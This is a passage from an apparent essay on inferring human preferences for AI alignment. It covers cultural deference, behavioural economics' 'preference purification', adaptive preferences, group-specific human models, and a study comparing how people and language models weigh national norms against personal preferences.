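| Constraint | The friends' expectations rule out A on half the occasions | 1.39 in favour of A, when A is allowed | A when allowed, otherwise B |
| Value | Meeting the expectation is worth 1.8 units to the student | 0.41 in favour of B | B |

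All three readings fit both percentages. More observations could show when the friends' expectations matter, but they may not show which reading is right. If the student never took A on some occasions and took it 80 per cent of the time on others, that pattern could come from a constraint, or from a distortion or a value that was very strong on some occasions and absent on others. Asking the student helps only if the learner already has a view about how to interpret the answer, since "I was happy to leave it" may be sincere or polite.

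Armstrong and Mindermann connect this problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They add that if an assistant assumes nothing about how rational a person is, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would make the assistant's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that helps to separate constraints from values. People sometimes follow a norm merely because it is convenient, but other people's interests can also be part of what they want, as when a parent cares about a child. Two students might both leave pen A on the table for different reasons. One who wants to avoid an awkward silence is closer to the first case, and one who is glad that a friend will get the pen is closer to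 the second.

### What people would choose without error

Behavioural economists have developed the error reading in the most detail. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes and criticises the approach. A planner who wants to help someone tries to work out what that person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and treats this purified preference as what the person really wants. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the approach in their book *Nudge*, say they want to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

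The approach works well when there is an independent standard of success. Some energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Hardly anyone would object to calling this a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same amount of electricity.

Suppose a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks, and the answers contradict one another. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues propose fitting a model of biased choice to the answers, removing the loss aversion and the distorted probabilities, and choosing the treatment by the preferences that remain. A reward learner does much the same when it estimates a bias and then acts on the reward without it. An engineer who includes a bias in the human model has therefore already decided that it is not part of what the person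 wants.

Calling a choice a mistake can be hard to defend. In a well-known experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Infante and colleagues accept that the difference seems irrational, but point out that it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, lists conformity among the flaws that distort preferences, along with inattention, short-sightedness and addiction. A planner who applied the list to the pens would probably discard the student's choice of B. But Hausman defines a preference as a ranking based on everything the person considers relevant, so a student who thinks about the friends' expectations and then takes B prefers B. He accepts that people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests,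 and that satisfying their preferences may then not make them better off. On this account, the student has made a mistake if the friends' presence interfered with the decision, but not if the student considered their expectations and decided to meet them, and a record of purchases does not show which happened.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists who use the approach draw on psychology to explain departures from rational choice, but they don't explain how the inner agent forms consistent preferences.

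To show why this matters, they imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more enjoyable the cake would be. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is more prominent, and Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover. If rationality somehow required SuperReasoner to rank the two, he could make up a ranking, but the manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

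Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification does not require an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A planner could use structural rationality as a standard for judging somebody's preferences without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside them.

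Even if Beck is right, coherence does not determine whether the student's choice of pen was a mistake, because a student can coherently like pen A more and leave it for a friend. SuperReasoner's powers would not remove the student's regard for others either, since better attention might make the friends' wishes more obvious and better self-control might make them easier to honour. Purification can correct a student who misread a label or forgot which pen was which. But a planner that also removes the influence of other people has to assume that a person's real preferences are private.

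### Acting well by meeting expectations

Many societies do not share that assumption. In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) contrast an independent view of the self, in which a person is separate from others and acts on inner attributes, with an interdependent view, in which relationships are part of who the person is. They associate the interdependent view with Japan and other Asian cultures, as well as African, Latin American and many southern European ones. They later developed the contrast into the disjoint and conjoint models of agency that Savani and colleagues used to explain the pen choices. Savani and colleagues add that Western philosophical traditions define freedom as acting on one's preferences, while Indian traditions treat it as the absence of preferences.

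In *What moves people to action?*, Markus (2016) argues that meeting others' expectations can be a genuine form of motivation. Markus, who also worked on the pen study, describes two students at the same school in San Francisco. Anne, who is European American, works hard because she wants to do well. Annie, who is Taiwanese American, works hard because her parents expect her to become well educated. A learner that counted only private wants would infer that Annie cares less about her studies than Anne does.

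In an experiment that Markus describes, high-school students failed a difficult test, wrote about either themselves or their mothers, and took another test. Asian American students attempted and solved more problems after writing about their mothers, while European American students solved more after writing about themselves.

Markus warns that people who explain others' actions with the wrong model of motivation may see irrationality, deficiency or immorality where there is none. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, some observers described residents who stayed as unmotivated. Many of these residents lacked the means to leave, and they spoke of staying strong, keeping their faith and caring for others. A learner that gives people a low β because their choices do not follow their private likings makes a similar mistake.

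This is good evidence against treating deference as a defect in itself. It does not establish that any particular act of deference is good for the person or that the expectation behind it is fair. The students who wrote about their mothers solved more problems, but a person can work harder for somebody else's goal while resenting it. Markus reports that people often feel autonomous when doing what others expect, which supports the value reading in those cases but leaves open the cases where they do not feel autonomous.

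### When people adapt to injustice

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose a woman grows up in a family that never lets its daughters study. She says she doesn't want to go to university, and she turns down a place when offered one. Her choice matches her stated liking, so a learner would infer a firm preference, and nothing in the data would cast doubt on it. The student who likes pen A and takes B at least shows a difference between liking and choice.

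One response is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when preferences change because people learn something. But the woman may know a great deal about universities. They also point out that when people adapt to an oppressive setting, their new preferences are neither more nor less informed than the old ones. Simply serving her current preferences raises another problem, because the assistant might also influence what she comes to want.

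The warning about adaptation is most useful when there is independent evidence of injustice, such as a rule that bars women from studying or a punishment for those who try. Without such evidence, it gives an engineer little guidance. All preferences develop in some society, including the Californian students' apparent dislike of pens that someone else had picked. An engineer who suspected adaptation only in societies that value deference would treat their own society's preferences as the natural ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found an obvious way to separate legitimate influences on people's values from illegitimate ones.

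### Standards for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop treating preferences as the final target. Instead, the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its role, and the system should meet those standards. They argue that chatbot developers already do something like this. Annotators who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard for answers, not reporting what they want for themselves.

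A general-purpose assistant would be held to the standard of a good assistant. It would not assume that it knows what somebody wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. It would admit that some options are hard to compare, and help people choose without declaring one option the best. It would respect the values behind a request and allow for those values to change. It would also respect third parties, and might refuse to help a user harm somebody.

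In the pen example, the assistant could mention that the student rated A higher and that friends may expect somebody else to have it, then leave the choice to the student. It would not have to decide whether the student's deference is an error.

The proposal works less well for systems that act without a conversation. A shop's website has to list one pen first, and that choice will probably influence what people buy. The ideal of a good assistant may also vary between societies. Neutral information suits people who think adults should decide for themselves, but someone who consults an elder for a firm recommendation may find neutrality unhelpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let society decide what the ideal contains, so people would disagree about deference again when they negotiated the standards.

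### A separate human model for each group

An engineer might avoid imposing one society's view by fitting a different human model to each group. The best argument for this is that the system would misinterpret fewer choices. A single model is not neutral either, because an engineer has to calibrate it on some population.

Suppose 70 per cent of a population behave like the student with the pens and take their favourite in 40 per cent of choices made in company. The other 30 per cent ignore expectations and take it 80 per cent of the time. A model is wrong about 70 per cent of these people if nobody in it defers, and about 30 per cent if everybody does.

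The gain in overall accuracy leaves particular people worse off. The 30 per cent may include members of a religious minority, people from another social class, and people who have deliberately broken with their community's norms. For somebody who has left a strict community, advice that assumes its rules could be worse than advice that ignores them. The group labels are also crude. Markus argues that working-class Americans have an interdependent model of agency, though for different reasons than people in Asia, so a single model for the United States would be wrong about many of them.

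Pooling judgments within a group can harm minorities too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators fail to notice some form of discrimination, a system that learns from them will probably cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the judgments of those most affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. Using a separate model for each country would not do this if each model followed its country's majority.

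A compromise is to use the group only as a starting guess. If a learner begins with a 70 per cent chance that a new user defers, and then sees that user take the favourite four times in a row in company, the chance becomes

0.7 × 0.4⁴ / (0.7 × 0.4⁴ + 0.3 × 0.8⁴) = 0.13

Four choices are enough to correct the stereotype in this example, but only if the system offers the user's favourite. If it hides pen A because the group model predicts that the user will decline it, the user cannot show that the prediction is wrong. The benefit may also be modest in practice, as it was for the reward models that Oh and colleagues adapted to seven countries.

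### Following norms at home and abroad

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied how people and language models choose between a country's norm and a personal preference. They took norms from two existing collections and had GPT-4o write a plausible conflicting preference for each norm. For example, a guest at a meal in India could either wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot.

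The participants were 200 people recruited online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read seven of 63 scenarios, each set in their own country, a nearby one or a distant one. For each one, they said what they would do themselves and what most people there would consider appropriate.

| Where the scenario takes place | Would follow the norm themselves | Think the norm is the appropriate choice | Average share choosing the more popular answer |
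|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

People said they would defer most to the norms of distant countries, less to those of nearby ones, and least to those of their own. But when they judged what was appropriate, they favoured the norm most often in nearby countries.

The difference between home and abroad is fairly convincing, but the one between near and far is less so. Borah and colleagues report 4,098 valid judgments, although 200 people answering two questions about each of seven scenarios would give only 2,800. If either total were spread evenly over the table, the 4.8-point difference between near and far would have a standard error of 2 to 3 points, or more if each person's answers tend to be similar.

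Borah and colleagues suggest that people defer to foreign norms out of respect, or because they don't know when an exception is acceptable. Guests may also feel obligations that locals do not. If engineers think about other countries this way, they may build human models that are more deferential than the people who live there.

National stereotypes predicted the answers poorly. Indian and British participants each chose the personal preference 23.9 per cent of the time, and Americans 22.9 per cent. Brazilians chose it most often, at 42.1 per cent, although Brazil has the lowest score of the five countries on a widely used index of individualism. These averages combine scenarios at home and abroad, and come from small online samples.

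The study does not directly measure choices against one's own liking, because GPT-4o made up the preferences. A participant who waits for the host may not want to start early. The participants also had only two options, so they could not compromise, for example by asking the host if they could begin.

The language models showed the opposite pattern. Six models, most of them small, least often allowed a personal preference when both people in the scenario came from the same country, even though locals may be the most aware of a norm's exceptions. They allowed it more often when the person acting was a foreigner. Larger versions of five of the models upheld the norm about 74 per cent of the time even when both people preferred to ignore it.

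Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country did not reliably help. On the survey questions, it reduced the average error in Qwen's rate of following norms from 18.8 to 14.6 percentage points but raised the error in DeepSeek's rate from 9.2 to 12.8.

In one Brazilian scenario, a friend near the front of a market queue waves the participant forward. The norm in the dataset is to put the friendship first and accept. Sixty to 80 per cent of the Brazilians who saw versions of this scenario said that accepting was appropriate, but at most 20 per cent said they would do it. These percentages are rough because only a few people answered each version. Still, a system using a human model based on what Brazilians consider appropriate would have moved most of them to the front of the queue, although they had said they would rather wait their turn.
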